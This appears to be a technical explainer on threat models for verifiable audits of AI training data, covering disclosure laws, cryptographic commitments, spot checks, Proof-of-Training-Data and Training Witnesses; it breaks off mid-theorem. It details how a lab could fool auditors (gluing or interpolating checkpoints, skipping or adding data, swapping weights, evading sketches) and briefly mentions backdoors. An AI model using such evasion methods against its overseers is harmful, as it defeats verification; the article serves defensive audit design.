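# Threat models for verifiable audits of AI training data, and whom each audit has to trust

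## What a training-data audit has to prove, and against whom

To build an AI model such as ChatGPT or Claude, a company collects a very large amount of text, images and other material and runs it through the model in batches. After each batch, a program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, so that it predicts the material a little better. Each adjustment is called a training step. The finished model depends heavily on what was in the batches, and outsiders have good reasons to ask about them. For example, a publisher may suspect that its books were used, or a government may want confirmation that instructions for making a pathogen were left out.

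In a training-data audit, an outside party (the auditor) checks claims about training data made by the organisation that trains the model (the lab). Labs usually treat their data and weights as trade secrets, so the auditor can rarely inspect everything. Researchers have proposed ways round this, but each works only against certain kinds of cheating. A threat model specifies which kinds by setting out who may attack, what they can do, what must stay protected and what is out of scope. A trust assumption is anything the audit cannot check and has to take as true, such as the honesty of a chip maker.

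### Why the labs' own reports are not enough

Two laws already require labs to describe their training data in public. Under Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act, anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market must publish a summary of its training content on a fixed template. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the template covers the kinds of data and their rough size, the large public datasets, and the names of the lab's crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically). It also covers the top 10% of the internet domains that the lab scraped, with a lighter rule for small firms, and whether the lab used data from its own users or AI-generated material. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office can fine a lab that ignores it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or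 €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. The summary must cover twelve items, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, and whether any of the material is under copyright, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. AB 2013 has no penalty of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) identifies the state's Unfair Competition Law as the likely route for enforcement.

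By late 2026 the best-known labs had published something under both laws. In California, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google posted notices by the January deadline, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. xAI, which makes Grok, also posted one while asking the courts to block the law, and its appeal was still undecided at the end of November. In Europe, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summaries from the leading developers in March. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running tally by the Dublin research group AIAL, has since reached 80 summaries, including some from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and xAI. The group also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary and have none. It gives the big labs mostly Cs for transparency and C to D+ for usefulness, while a few small open projects get As.

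OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a typical example. OpenAI selects the largest size category for text, "More than 10 trillion tokens" (a token is a word or a piece of one). It names one dataset, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not the edition it used. In the template's space for domain names, OpenAI lists types of site, such as technical repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". A novelist can learn from the seven-page summary that OpenAI used a lot of web text, but not whether that text included her books.

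More detail would help, but it would still be the lab's own account. If a lab left one domain off an otherwise complete list, a reader couldn't tell from the list. The European Commission's *Recital 108* page says the AI Office should monitor whether labs have met the duty "without verifying or proceeding to a work-by-work assessment" of the data for copyright compliance, so the Office doesn't have to look for such omissions. It can also formally request information. In late August 2026 it sent its first such requests, on safety and on copyright, to more than thirty companies, as Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported. A company that answers with false information risks a fine, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, but the size of that risk depends on how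 likely someone is to detect that the answer is false.

Data owners are in a weaker position than the regulator because they cannot send such requests. Like Company sued Google in Hungary over its news articles, and the case went to the EU's Court of Justice. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advised the court that nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on those articles, so the questions about training were hypothetical. Google may never have used the articles, but Like Company cannot inspect Google's training set to find out.

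An outsider can query the finished model and guess from its behaviour whether a given item was in the training data, a technique known as membership inference. In *PoT*, a short proposal for cryptographic audits of training, Sun and Zhang (2023) put the accuracy of the best such attack they knew of at 63.7% on a benchmark of small pictures. Random guessing is right 50% of the time when half the pictures were in the training data, so the attack provides weak evidence for a lawsuit and even weaker evidence for a treaty.

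So the outsider needs the lab's cooperation in a form that does not depend on the lab's good faith. A Commission consultation on copyright that closed on 3 November 2026 listed record keeping and independent audits among possible new duties for labs, according to Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026). The Commission stressed that the list did not indicate its preferences.

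### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose a lab called Tarn releases a model and declares a training set of ten million documents. A publisher worries about its novels. Tarn might make any of these claims:

- The declared dataset contains none of the publisher's novels. This is a content claim, and it concerns the dataset alone.
- Tarn trained the model on the declared dataset, all of it. This is a use claim. It ties the dataset to the model.
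- Tarn trained the model on nothing else. This is an exclusivity claim, and it concerns everything that Tarn did not declare.

Each can be true while the other two are false.

| What Tarn actually did | Content | Use | Exclusivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built a clean dataset for show and trained on a different one, full of the novels | true | false | false |
| Trained on the whole declared dataset, which does contain some of the novels, and on a second batch of novels that it kept quiet about | false | true | false |
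| Trained on half of the declared dataset and on nothing outside it, although the dataset contains some of the novels | false | false | true |

Which claims an audit needs depends on the question. To establish that Tarn did *not* train on the novels, the auditor needs the content claim and the exclusivity claim, but not the use claim. If everything Tarn used came from the declared dataset, and the dataset has no novels in it, then the model was not trained on them. To establish that Tarn *did* train on a certain novel, the auditor needs the use claim and a content claim that the novel is in the dataset, but not the exclusivity claim. The use claim also matters by itself when a lab has promised to include something, such as examples that teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. In the last row of the table, Tarn could have skipped exactly those examples in training.

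Some of these three claims are much harder to prove than others. An auditor with access to a dataset can settle a content claim by searching the dataset, at least for exact copies. A use claim requires evidence about a computation that has already finished. Exclusivity is the hardest to prove because it is a negative claim about everything the lab might have done on any computer at any time, including before the declared run began. If Tarn started from the weights of an older model, that model's training data counts too.

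Content can also enter a training dataset indirectly, through text generated by older models. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification of a prior model, but also that the company used GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 to generate some of its training data. A search for exact copies can miss a book that an older model paraphrased in that data. A later section covers such transformed content.

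### The parties and the attackers

Up to six parties appear in the threat models for these audits. Few schemes involve all of them.

| Party | What it wants to protect | How it might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | Its data, weights and training methods, and its name | Lie about what it trained on |
| Auditor | The correctness of its verdict | Pry, leak, or give a dishonest verdict |
| Data owner, such as a publisher or a patient | Control over the work or the record | Claim a use that never happened |
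| Hardware vendor | Its secret signing keys and its reputation | Vouch for a chip or a program that is not genuine |
| Neutral party, which runs a site or a computer for both sides | Its standing with both | Favour one of them |
| Outside attacker | Nothing in the audit | Steal data or weights, or tamper with either |

To ask whether a lab used an unpublished manuscript or a medical record, the data owner may have to show it to the lab or the auditor, so the owner also needs protection from them.

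A threat model then states how badly each party may behave. Cryptographers usually work with three types. An honest-but-curious party follows the agreed procedure but keeps everything it sees and tries to learn more than it should. An example is an auditor that runs only the permitted tests but later searches the results for hints about the lab's recipe. A malicious party may do anything that serves its ends, including forging records, feeding in false data or quitting partway through. An audit that holds up against it gives the strongest guarantee but usually costs the most. A covert party will cheat only if it is unlikely to be caught. This is probably the most realistic model of a large company with customers and a share price to protect, and much cheaper audits can deter such a party.

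In Sun and Zhang's scheme, a government agency checks the training and endorses the result, after which data owners can ask the lab whether particular works were in the training set. The lab may be malicious, using data it has no right to or departing from the prescribed training procedure. Sun and Zhang trust the agency to endorse honestly but assume that it may try to learn the lab's data and weights during the check, so the proofs have to hide both. The lab and the data owners may also try to learn each other's private data. The threat model excludes attackers with quantum computers.

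The audit here relies heavily on the agency. Data owners never check the training themselves, which saves them work, but a writer who does not trust the government gets little from its endorsement. Which type of adversary to assume depends on the relationship between the parties. A lab may reasonably treat its own country's regulator as honest but curious and a foreign government's inspectors as malicious, even if both ask for the same files. A threat model should also state which parties may work together. An audit that can withstand a lying lab or a lying chip vendor alone can still fail if the two cooperate.

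### How each side can attack the other

A lab that wants to deceive its auditor has four main options.

- It can hand over a false dataset, clean and plausible, that it never used. This defeats the use claim. However thoroughly the auditor searches the files, the search says nothing about the model.
- It can declare its real dataset but leave part of it out. Such undeclared data defeats the exclusivity claim, and a small amount is enough: a few hundred documents on a dangerous subject may matter more than the ten million harmless ones around them.
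- It can swap the model, so that the auditor examines one set of weights and the public gets another. Every claim may then be true, of a model that nobody uses.
- It can find out the tests in advance. If Tarn knows which titles the auditor will search for, or which training steps the auditor will re-run, it need only be honest about those.

An audit also has to address the lab's own fears, or no lab will agree to it. The most obvious risk is that an auditor with a full copy of the data and weights could leak them, sell them or lose them to a hacker. The auditor could also go beyond the agreed scope, for example by using access granted for finding pirated novels to learn which licensed sources the lab relies on or how much computer code it puts in the mixture. Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot, because each can halve the remaining possibilities, so twenty well-chosen questions can pick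 out one possibility from about a million. A lab therefore has reason to want the questions fixed beforehand and limited in number.

Finally, the auditor or a data owner may falsely accuse the lab. If the evidence is secret, an honest lab may be unable to clear itself without publishing the data it wanted to protect. The best defence is evidence that a third party can re-check without trusting either side. Who appoints and pays that third party is a separate problem, which also arises with neutral facilities for rival states.

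### The tools

Most of the proposals in the following sections combine a handful of tools from cryptography and hardware design.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, adding a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. So if Tarn gives the auditor a dataset's hash in January, it cannot pass off a different dataset as the original in June.

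A Merkle tree extends this to a large collection. The lab hashes every document, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. To show that a document is in the collection, the lab reveals only the neighbouring hashes on the path from that document to the root. For a billion documents, that is about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte. If the tree is suitably arranged, the lab can also prove that a document is absent.

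Sun and Zhang tested both kinds of proof on CIFAR-10, a standard image collection with 50,000 small pictures in its training set. With SHA-256, the proof that ten pictures were absent took 147 hashes and about a millisecond to verify. The proof that ten pictures were present took 2,530 hashes and 79 milliseconds. All the answers were correct about what was in the tree, but if Tarn keeps a novel out of the tree and trains on it anyway, the proof of absence will still be valid.

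A commitment is a short published value that fixes some data without revealing it. The lab makes one by mixing a secret random number into the data and hashing the result. Without that number, an outsider who suspected that the data included a certain book could hash the book and compare. The lab can later open the commitment by revealing the data and the number, and it cannot open it to anything else. This shows that the lab had settled on its account of the data by the time it published the commitment, which greatly helps an auditor who picks the tests afterwards, but it does not show that the account is true.

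A zero-knowledge proof lets an auditor verify that a statement about hidden data is true without learning anything else about the data. Tarn could prove, for example, that the dataset behind its commitment contains no document from a certain list. Soundness protects the auditor by ensuring that a false claim fails the check except with a small stated probability, but it applies only to the exact statement proved. A proof that the committed dataset contains no novels supports a claim about content. It does not show that the lab trained on that dataset (use) or that it trained on nothing else (exclusivity). The lab also has to do far more computing to produce such a proof than to carry out the ­calculation being proved.

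A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter what happens inside it. The lab can load its private data into the enclave, where an agreed program can inspect it, and only the result comes out.

The auditor still has to know that the agreed program is the one running, and uses attestation to check this. The chip hashes the program and signs the hash with a secret key whose origin the vendor certifies. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the agreed program. This assumes that the vendor is honest and that nobody has extracted the key, which the section on the TEE.fail attack examines. Attestation also verifies only the program, so if Tarn loads a false dataset into a genuine enclave, the auditor receives a genuine signature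 on a report about the wrong data.

### What a spot check can catch

The most direct test of a use claim is to repeat the training and check whether it produces the same weights. For a large model, that would cost about as much as the original run, so the auditor might re-run a random sample of steps instead.

Let *p* be the chance that the auditor checks any given step, and let *k* be the number of false steps, meaning steps in which the lab did something other than what it recorded. The auditor misses one particular false step with probability 1 − *p*. If the choices are independent, the auditor misses all *k* of them with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times, or (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of catching at least one is what remains:

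1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If the auditor checks 1% of the steps, the results are as follows.

| False steps | Chance that the auditor catches at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

For a given *p*, the auditor's chance of catching the lab depends on the number of false steps, not the total length of the run. As a rule of thumb, that chance reaches 95% at about 3/*p* false steps. A lab that falsifies 10,000 steps of a 100,000-step run is practically certain to fail a 1% check.

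Sampling is poor at catching small amounts of cheating, and a single step can hold a lot of text. Suppose each of Tarn's steps uses four million tokens and a novel is about 130,000. Thirty novels then fit into one step, and the auditor has a 1% chance of finding them. To raise that chance to 95%, the auditor would have to check 95% of the run, which defeats the purpose of sampling.

How well a 1% chance of detection deters cheating depends on the attacker. A malicious lab that does not mind being found out will cheat anyway. A covert lab will weigh the gain from cheating against the penalty for being caught. Suppose it gains €10 million if the cheating goes unnoticed and loses €90 million if it is caught. It then breaks even at a 10% chance of detection. If each step has a 1% chance of being checked, cheating is profitable on average with ten or fewer false steps. The auditor can lower that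 limit by checking more steps, and a regulator can lower it by raising the penalty.

The formula also assumes that checking a false step always exposes it. Re-running a step on different hardware can give slightly different numbers, so the auditor must allow some tolerance, and a careful cheat may be able to keep false steps within it. If a check exposes a false step only half the time, the effective value of *p* falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the chance of catching 100 false steps drops from 63% to 39%. A tighter tolerance makes an honest lab more likely to fail a check by accident. If that happens in one check in a thousand, an auditor who makes 1,000 checks has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. An audit therefore needs a rule, agreed before checking begins, for what happens after a failed check.

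The lab must also commit to its record of the whole run before anyone draws the sample, and it must have no influence over the draw. Otherwise it knows which steps to keep clean, and the percentages in the table don't hold. The auditor can sample only the steps that are in the record. If Tarn finishes the declared run and then trains for one more day on the novels without recording it, the sample will contain no false step. To catch this, the auditor would have to notice that the weights Tarn released differ from the final weights in its record.

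## Proof-of-Training-Data and the fully trusted auditor

An audit is easiest to design if the lab can fully trust the auditor. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) made that assumption in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, where they defined the Proof-of-Training-Data problem of how a lab can convince an outsider that a particular dataset produced a particular set of weights. Under their solution, the lab gives the auditor its data, code and saved weights, and the auditor keeps them secret. They left the protection of those secrets to future work.

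The only attacker is therefore the lab, which Choi and colleagues treat as a covert party. They define a valid protocol as one that very probably accepts an honest lab and very probably rejects any false dataset that a lab could feasibly construct. They don't prove that their protocol meets this standard, because the theory of deep learning is not developed enough. Instead, they tested it against some attacks of their own and the published attacks on Proof-of-Learning, an older scheme in which a lab shows that it did the work of training a model.

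### The transcript and the seed

The lab submits a training transcript, which consists of the dataset, the training code and settings, and a series of checkpoints. Checkpoints are copies of the weights that labs routinely save during training. A segment is the training between two neighbouring checkpoints. Re-training every segment would take too much compute, so the protocol runs tests that need little compute on all of them and re-trains only a few.

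Training normally starts from random weights and takes the documents in a random order. If the lab could choose either freely, it could work backwards from the finished model, for example by declaring a "random" start that already lies close to the final weights. It could also craft documents that push the weights in a convenient direction. To prevent this, the protocol derives the randomness from the data:

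seed = H( H(*d*₁), H(*d*₂), …, H(*d*ₐ), *r* )

Here H is a hash function, the *d*s are the documents, and *r* is a 32-bit number that the lab picks so it can run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines the starting weights, the order of the documents, and which documents the lab holds out for testing. If Tarn changes one comma in one document, it gets a different seed, and therefore unrelated starting weights and a different document order. So Tarn cannot train on pirated novels and later substitute a clean dataset, because the clean dataset would have required a different run. It also cannot tailor a document to the weights the model will have when it trains on that document, because those weights depend on the finished dataset.

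The seed also closes one gap in an exclusivity claim, because a lab that secretly started from an older model's weights would fail the check on the first checkpoint. However, the argument that a lab cannot search for a convenient seed is informal. It relies on large networks reaching very different final weights from different initial weights, and it fails for simple linear models, which reach the same result from any initial weights.

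The protocol requires the data to exist before training begins. A lab can add datasets in batches, with a new seed for each, but the protocol does not cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own training data by attempting tasks. This limitation matters more now than in 2023, because labs rely much more on reinforcement learning to teach models to reason and act as agents.

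### The memorisation test

The cheap tests use a side effect of training. A model's loss on a document measures how badly it predicts the text, so lower is better. For a short time after training on a document, the model predicts it unusually well. Choi and colleagues define the memorisation of a document *d* by weights *W* as:

M(*d*, *W*) = (average loss of *W* on the held-out documents) − (loss of *W* on *d*)

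Suppose a checkpoint has an average loss of 3.2 on held-out documents and 3.0 on one of Tarn's declared documents. Its memorisation of that document is 0.2. The document may simply be easy to predict, so the auditor also calculates how much the figure has changed since the previous checkpoint:

ΔM = M(*d*, *W*ᵢ) − M(*d*, *W*ᵢ₋₁)

In an honest run, average memorisation of a segment's documents peaks at the checkpoint immediately after that segment and then slowly fades. In a grid of these averages, with segments as rows and checkpoints as columns, the highest values lie along the diagonal.

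The same measure can confirm the order of the data. The auditor samples documents from a segment and counts how many have a ΔM above the median for the whole dataset. If the lab did not train on them at that point, each has a 50% chance of being above the median. If 70 out of 100 are above it, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is about one in 25,000.

The main experiments used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters (weights). Choi and colleagues trained it on 8.8 billion tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined three models from the Pythia suite, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Pythia's developer, EleutherAI, trained them on a large text collection called the Pile and published the exact order of the data. The memorisation effect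 was clearer in the larger models. In the smallest, it nearly vanished towards the end of training, when each step changes the weights less, but in the 1-billion-parameter model it remained visible to the end. That trend is encouraging for audits of much larger models, though the paper did not test any.

With these tools, the audit proceeds as follows:

1. The auditor checks that the last checkpoint matches the model in question.
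2. The auditor hashes the dataset, recomputes the seed, and checks the starting weights and the data order against it.
3. In every segment, the auditor measures memorisation on a 1% sample of the documents. This tests the order and gives an estimate of how much declared data the lab skipped.
4. The auditor checks that the loss on held-out documents changes smoothly, and that the weights moved about as far as they did in neighbouring segments.
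5. Segments that look wrong go on a list for re-training, along with a few that the auditor picks at random.
6. The auditor re-trains the listed segments and compares the results with the lab's checkpoints, allowing for a small difference.

The random picks in step 5 provide a baseline. If Tarn added undeclared data to every segment, the weights would move too far in all of them, so none would stand out.

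Choi and colleagues estimate that the new memorisation tests take 1.3% as much computing as the original training. The auditor needs four sets of loss measurements, each on 1% of the data, and measuring loss takes about a third of the computing that training does. The 1.3% excludes re-training. The GPT-2 run had only 18 segments, so re-training one would add 5.6%, over four times as much computing as all the memorisation tests.

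### Four ways to fake a transcript

In a **gluing** attack, the lab joins the early checkpoints of one run to the late checkpoints of another, which hides whatever data the second run used before the join. The auditor looks for a sudden jump in the weights. In a simulated case with the join after GPT-2's ninth checkpoint, the jump was obvious. A second sign was that checkpoints after the join showed no lingering memorization of data from the segments before it. Re-training the segment at the join would show whether the checkpoints had been glued.

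**Interpolation.** To avoid the jump, a lab can insert made-up checkpoints that are weighted averages of the checkpoints on either side of it. Choi and colleagues found that carefully chosen averages left no irregularity in the held-out loss. But the made-up checkpoints had not been trained on the data the transcript assigned to them, so the diagonal disappeared from the memorisation grid. A 1% sample was enough to show this for both GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The test would be weaker against a lab that also trained each made-up checkpoint on its declared segment. The preprint suggests that the extra movement in the weights might reveal this, but it reports no experiment.

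In **subtraction**, the lab claims to have trained on data that it skipped, such as examples of refusing dangerous requests. The auditor compares declared documents with held-out ones. By definition, 10% of held-out documents fall in the lowest tenth of held-out ΔM values. About 10% of skipped documents should fall there too, but documents the lab trained on rarely should. If 2% of the declared documents do, then the lab skipped at most about 2/10, or 20%, of them.

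In tests on GPT-2 with 0%, 5%, 50% and 95% of a segment missing, this estimate consistently distinguished the honest segment from the others. It also worked on the two larger Pythia models but gave a poor bound on the smallest. The estimate is only an upper limit, so an auditor who suspects subtraction has to re-train the segment to confirm it. The derivation assumes the lab skipped documents at random. A lab that left out only its refusal examples would violate this assumption, and if there were few such examples, a 1% sample might contain hardly any.

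Adding undeclared data is the attack that matters most to a publisher or a weapons inspector, and the protocol handles it worst. The memorisation test cannot detect undeclared data because the auditor does not have the documents to test. The auditor can still measure how far the weights moved. Choi and colleagues added either 50% more web text or 5% more data from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to a single segment of the GPT-2 run. Both additions produced a visible spike in the distance, and re-training then gave weights that differed from the lab's by more than honest re-runs differed from each other. On the smallest Pythia model, re-training also exposed an addition of one thirty-second of a segment.

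These are large additions. In the GPT-2 run, 5% of a segment was about 25 million tokens, or some 190 novels, so a single novel would be less than 0.03% of the segment. Choi and colleagues say that their method misses modest additions in a few segments, and so cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that a backdoor can take only a few documents. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) also found, in a direct comparison, that the method could not reliably detect added data.

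Choi and colleagues did not test whether a lab could, without harming the model, combine attacks, make small direct changes to the weights, or misreport its settings so that the weights appear to move a normal distance.

### Why a re-run never quite matches

Re-training decides every suspicious case, so the audit depends on how closely an honest re-run matches the original. Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a common 16-bit format. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 and then 1 gives 1. But if the computer first adds −65,504 and 1, the result, −65,503, does not fit the format and rounds to −65,504, so the total is 0.

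Labs train models on GPUs, chips that carry out thousands of such operations at once. Different types of GPU divide up the work differently. Even on a single GPU, the software often runs a quick speed test and picks whichever method is fastest at that moment, so the order can change between runs. The resulting differences are tiny at first but grow over many steps.

It is hard to decide how much difference the auditor should allow. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured the differences that arise when training is re-run honestly, using four small models. For an image classifier re-run on the same GPU, the weights differed by about 10⁻⁸. When they switched on a setting that fixes the order of operations, the difference on the same GPU fell to zero, but between two different GPUs it was about 10⁻⁶. An auditor who had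 set the limit at 10⁻⁸ would therefore have failed an honest lab that used a different kind of GPU from the auditor's.

A looser limit gives a dishonest lab more room to cheat. Suliman and colleagues also tested published methods for swapping the data in a training step for other data that changes the weights in nearly the same way. When these methods replaced a whole batch, the error was at least 100 times the honest error, and at least 10,000 times in the more precise number formats, so a well-informed auditor would notice. But when they replaced one example in a batch of 100, using the low-precision format bfloat16, the error was sometimes no larger than the honest error. As with data addition, the auditor is likely to catch large changes but may miss a single document.

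### Recording the rounding decisions

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removed the noise altogether. In its setting, a client pays a provider to train a model on the client's dataset and worries that the provider will add something harmful or cut corners. The scheme is "optimistic" because the client accepts the model unless an auditor challenges it.

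Both sides calculate with 64-bit numbers and round the results to 32 bits after each layer of the network. Most of the noise is in the last digits, so rounding removes it, except when a result is close to a rounding boundary. If one GPU gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3, and the two runs diverge. The provider therefore logs whether it rounded up or down, and the auditor rounds the same way in these borderline cases.

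The auditor can then repeat the entire run and expect identical weights. Each side hashes its checkpoints into a Merkle tree, and the two sides compare roots. If the roots differ, they work down the trees to find the first checkpoint where they disagree, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints. A judge with little computing power can re-run only the training between that checkpoint and the previous one and penalise whichever side is wrong, so an honest provider has some protection against a false accusation.

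Srivastava and colleagues obtained exact matches between all pairs of three Nvidia GPU types, both for an image model with 23 million parameters and for GPT-2 further trained on Shakespeare. An extra document in the provider's run would change the weights and therefore the hashes, so this method can expose the small additions that Proof-of-Training-Data misses.

However, this method requires much more computation and storage. Training took the provider 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times, so the auditor does more work than the original training would have needed. The compressed log for GPT-2 took about 20 megabytes per 512-token step. At that rate, a log for the 8.8-billion-token run of Choi and colleagues would fill more than 300 terabytes. The auditor would not need nearly all of that data, because it needed only 20 to 25 corrections per step. The method also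 did not cover training spread across many machines, which is how labs train large models.

The log lets a dishonest provider choose which way to round in borderline cases. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this freedom is too limited to plant a chosen backdoor, because the provider must still use the agreed data and settings, but they leave a full analysis to later work.

Few organisations can afford to repeat a large training run. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that a client could have two competing providers audit each other, since a competitor has the computers, the expertise and probably some motivation to find fault. One honest auditor is enough to expose a false run, so a client can make the verdict more reliable by hiring several. But every auditor receives the training settings and can reconstruct the weights, so each additional one makes a leak more likely. A lab with a closed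 model would hardly want to give a rival its settings or weights.

Later work may make the rounding logs unnecessary. Badash and colleagues, who include two of the three researchers behind the logs, worked out how several Nvidia chips round during matrix multiplication, the main operation in training. They can now reproduce that rounding exactly on an ordinary processor if they know which GPU the lab used. Donaghy and colleagues instead trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters after fixing the order of every operation in advance. Anyone can repeat any of its training steps, bit for bit, on a range of ordinary hardware, and many volunteers can share the work. They published all the data and checkpoints, so an auditor has no secrets to leak.

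Fixing the order slows computation. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a speed loss of about 20% in matrix multiplication for one such rewrite. It also describes the training software of DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, as deterministic from end to end, so at least one leading developer has accepted the slowdown. *TAO* (2025) instead keeps the tolerance but sets it separately for each type of operation. Exact repetition solves only the problem of noise. An auditor who re-runs a sample of steps will still miss data added in the others, at the rates given by the spot-check formula.

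### What trust in the auditor buys and costs

Because the auditor sees everything, the audit can be cheap and needs no special chips or cryptographic proofs. The lab fixes its seed and data order and otherwise trains as usual. The auditor can search the full dataset for any title or topic, including ones nobody thought of beforehand. Several auditors can examine the same transcript, so a verdict need not depend on one person's competence. Choi and colleagues hoped such audits would help build trust between competing companies and countries.

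The auditor needs suitable hardware as well as discretion. Choi and colleagues note that re-training may be impossible if the lab uses rare or proprietary machines. The audit starts only when a lab declares a model. They compare the audit to inspections of declared nuclear launchers under the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, and contrast it with monitoring for uranium enrichment as it happens.

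The lab bears the main risk, because the threat model leaves out every attack by the auditor and the protocol has no defence against leaks or prying. Choi and colleagues suggest that the lab could at first supply only hashes, then bring the data and weights to a secure computer cluster that both sides trust and that is cut off from outside networks. That would make theft harder, but the two sides would still have to agree on who runs the cluster. A lab might accept this with its own country's regulator, but is unlikely to accept it with a competitor or a hostile government.

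## Training Witnesses and the signed record of every training step

Under Proof-of-Training-Data, the auditor starts checking only after training has finished and has to see everything. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma move most of the checking into the run itself. While the lab trains, a program on the lab's own machines keeps a signed record of every training step and immediately re-runs about one step in a hundred. The auditor checks the record afterwards and needs the weights from the start and end of the run, but not the dataset or the training code. The scheme therefore suits labs that publish their models or are willing to show the weights to an outsider.

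The scheme involves a trainer (the lab), a verifier (the auditor) and a recording program that runs beside the training. The lab is the attacker. It writes the training script, runs the data pipeline and controls the machines' memory and storage, and it may collude with the recording program. Liu and Sharma assume that the lab cannot break standard cryptography or corrupt the attested core, a small part of the recording program that holds the signing keys. The whole scheme depends on this core because it decides which steps to re-run and signs the results.

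### Building the record

Before training begins, the core writes and signs an opening entry containing a fresh random number, hashes of the starting weights and the training code, and the share of steps it will re-run. The core also measures the size of the compiled code, because without a size limit Tarn could hide a library of novels in the code and declare a harmless dataset.

For every training step, the program then does the following:

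1. It records a sketch of the current weights (a much shorter list of numbers computed from them) and a hash of the batch. It also hashes the optimizer state, the running averages that most training methods keep alongside the weights.
2. The lab carries out the step with whatever code it likes, and the program records a sketch of the new weights and a hash of the new optimizer state.
3. The core hashes these entries together with the previous record and some secret material, and turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.01 or less, the core re-runs the step.
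4. In a re-run, the core restores the old weights and applies the declared code to the declared batch. It compares the sketch and the full optimizer state with what the lab committed to. It also picks one weight at random and puts both versions of it on the record.
5. The core signs the entry, which includes a hash of the entry before it. It then retires the signing key and derives the next one by hashing the old one.

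The lab commits to its result before the draw, so it cannot run only the sampled steps honestly. The core re-runs a step on the lab's own chips, moments after the original and with the same compiled code, which avoids most of the rounding noise that Choi and colleagues encountered. The lab gets only one attempt for each opening random number, and an abandoned run counts as a failure. Otherwise the lab could restart until the draw missed every false step. This rule could be hard to apply in practice, because large training runs often crash even when the lab is honest.

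When the lab releases a model, the auditor recomputes its sketch and full hash and looks for both in the signed record. If Tarn kept training after the declared run ended, the released weights will not be in the record.

The record also lets the auditor search for particular texts. Besides the hash of the whole batch, the program stores a fingerprint of every run of *L* consecutive tokens, for a fixed *L*. A publisher can fingerprint its novels in the same way and look for matches. If the record is accurate, a match shows that the lab trained on that passage. If there is no match, the lab did not train on those exact words, although the search would miss a paraphrase. Liu and Sharma have built a public website that runs this search automatically on records as they arrive and reports how much of the text comes from known collections.

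An auditor with the full list of these fingerprints could probably reconstruct the text. Liu and Sharma define each fingerprint as a simple sum modulo a large prime, and the auditor has to know the formula to look for matches. Two neighbouring windows differ only in the token that drops out at one end and the token that comes in at the other. For each of the roughly 100,000 possible values of the first token, the formula gives a value for the second, and almost always only one pair makes sense. A lab that wants to hide its data from the auditor would need someone else to hold the list and answer the queries, or a fingerprint that reveals less.

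### Why small changes show up in the sketch

Saving a full copy of the weights at every step would take too much time and storage, so the program records a smaller sketch of them. It multiplies each row of weights by a fixed matrix, which measures the row along a limited number of fixed directions. If the sketch keeps 1% as many numbers, the program records 20 numbers for a row of 2,000 weights.

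If the lab changes the row by an amount δ, and *Q* is the matrix, the sketch stays the same only if

δ*Q* = 0

To stay hidden, a change has to satisfy all 20 equations at once. The program draws the directions at random, so any 20 rows of *Q* are independent, and no change to 20 or fewer weights can satisfy every equation. The lab has to alter at least 21 weights in the row, in exactly the right proportions, which an accidental or careless change will practically never do.

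A careful lab might alter the weights without changing the sketch. The directions are public, because the auditor has to recompute the sketch of the released model, so the lab can solve for a change that leaves the sketch the same. The comparison of one randomly chosen weight is meant to catch this. It will probably detect a change spread over most of the weights and miss a change to only a few, but changing only a few limits what the lab can usefully do.

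### What the theorem guarantees

Liu and Sharma prove a soundness theorem in two parts. Call a step false if the recorded result is not what the declared code produces from the declared batch. The first part says that a record with at least *k* false steps passes with a probability that shrinks as *k* grows:

Pr[auditor accepts | at least *k* false steps] ≤ ε^*k*

The second part concerns an honest record with a swapped model. If no step is false but the released weights do not appear in the record, then
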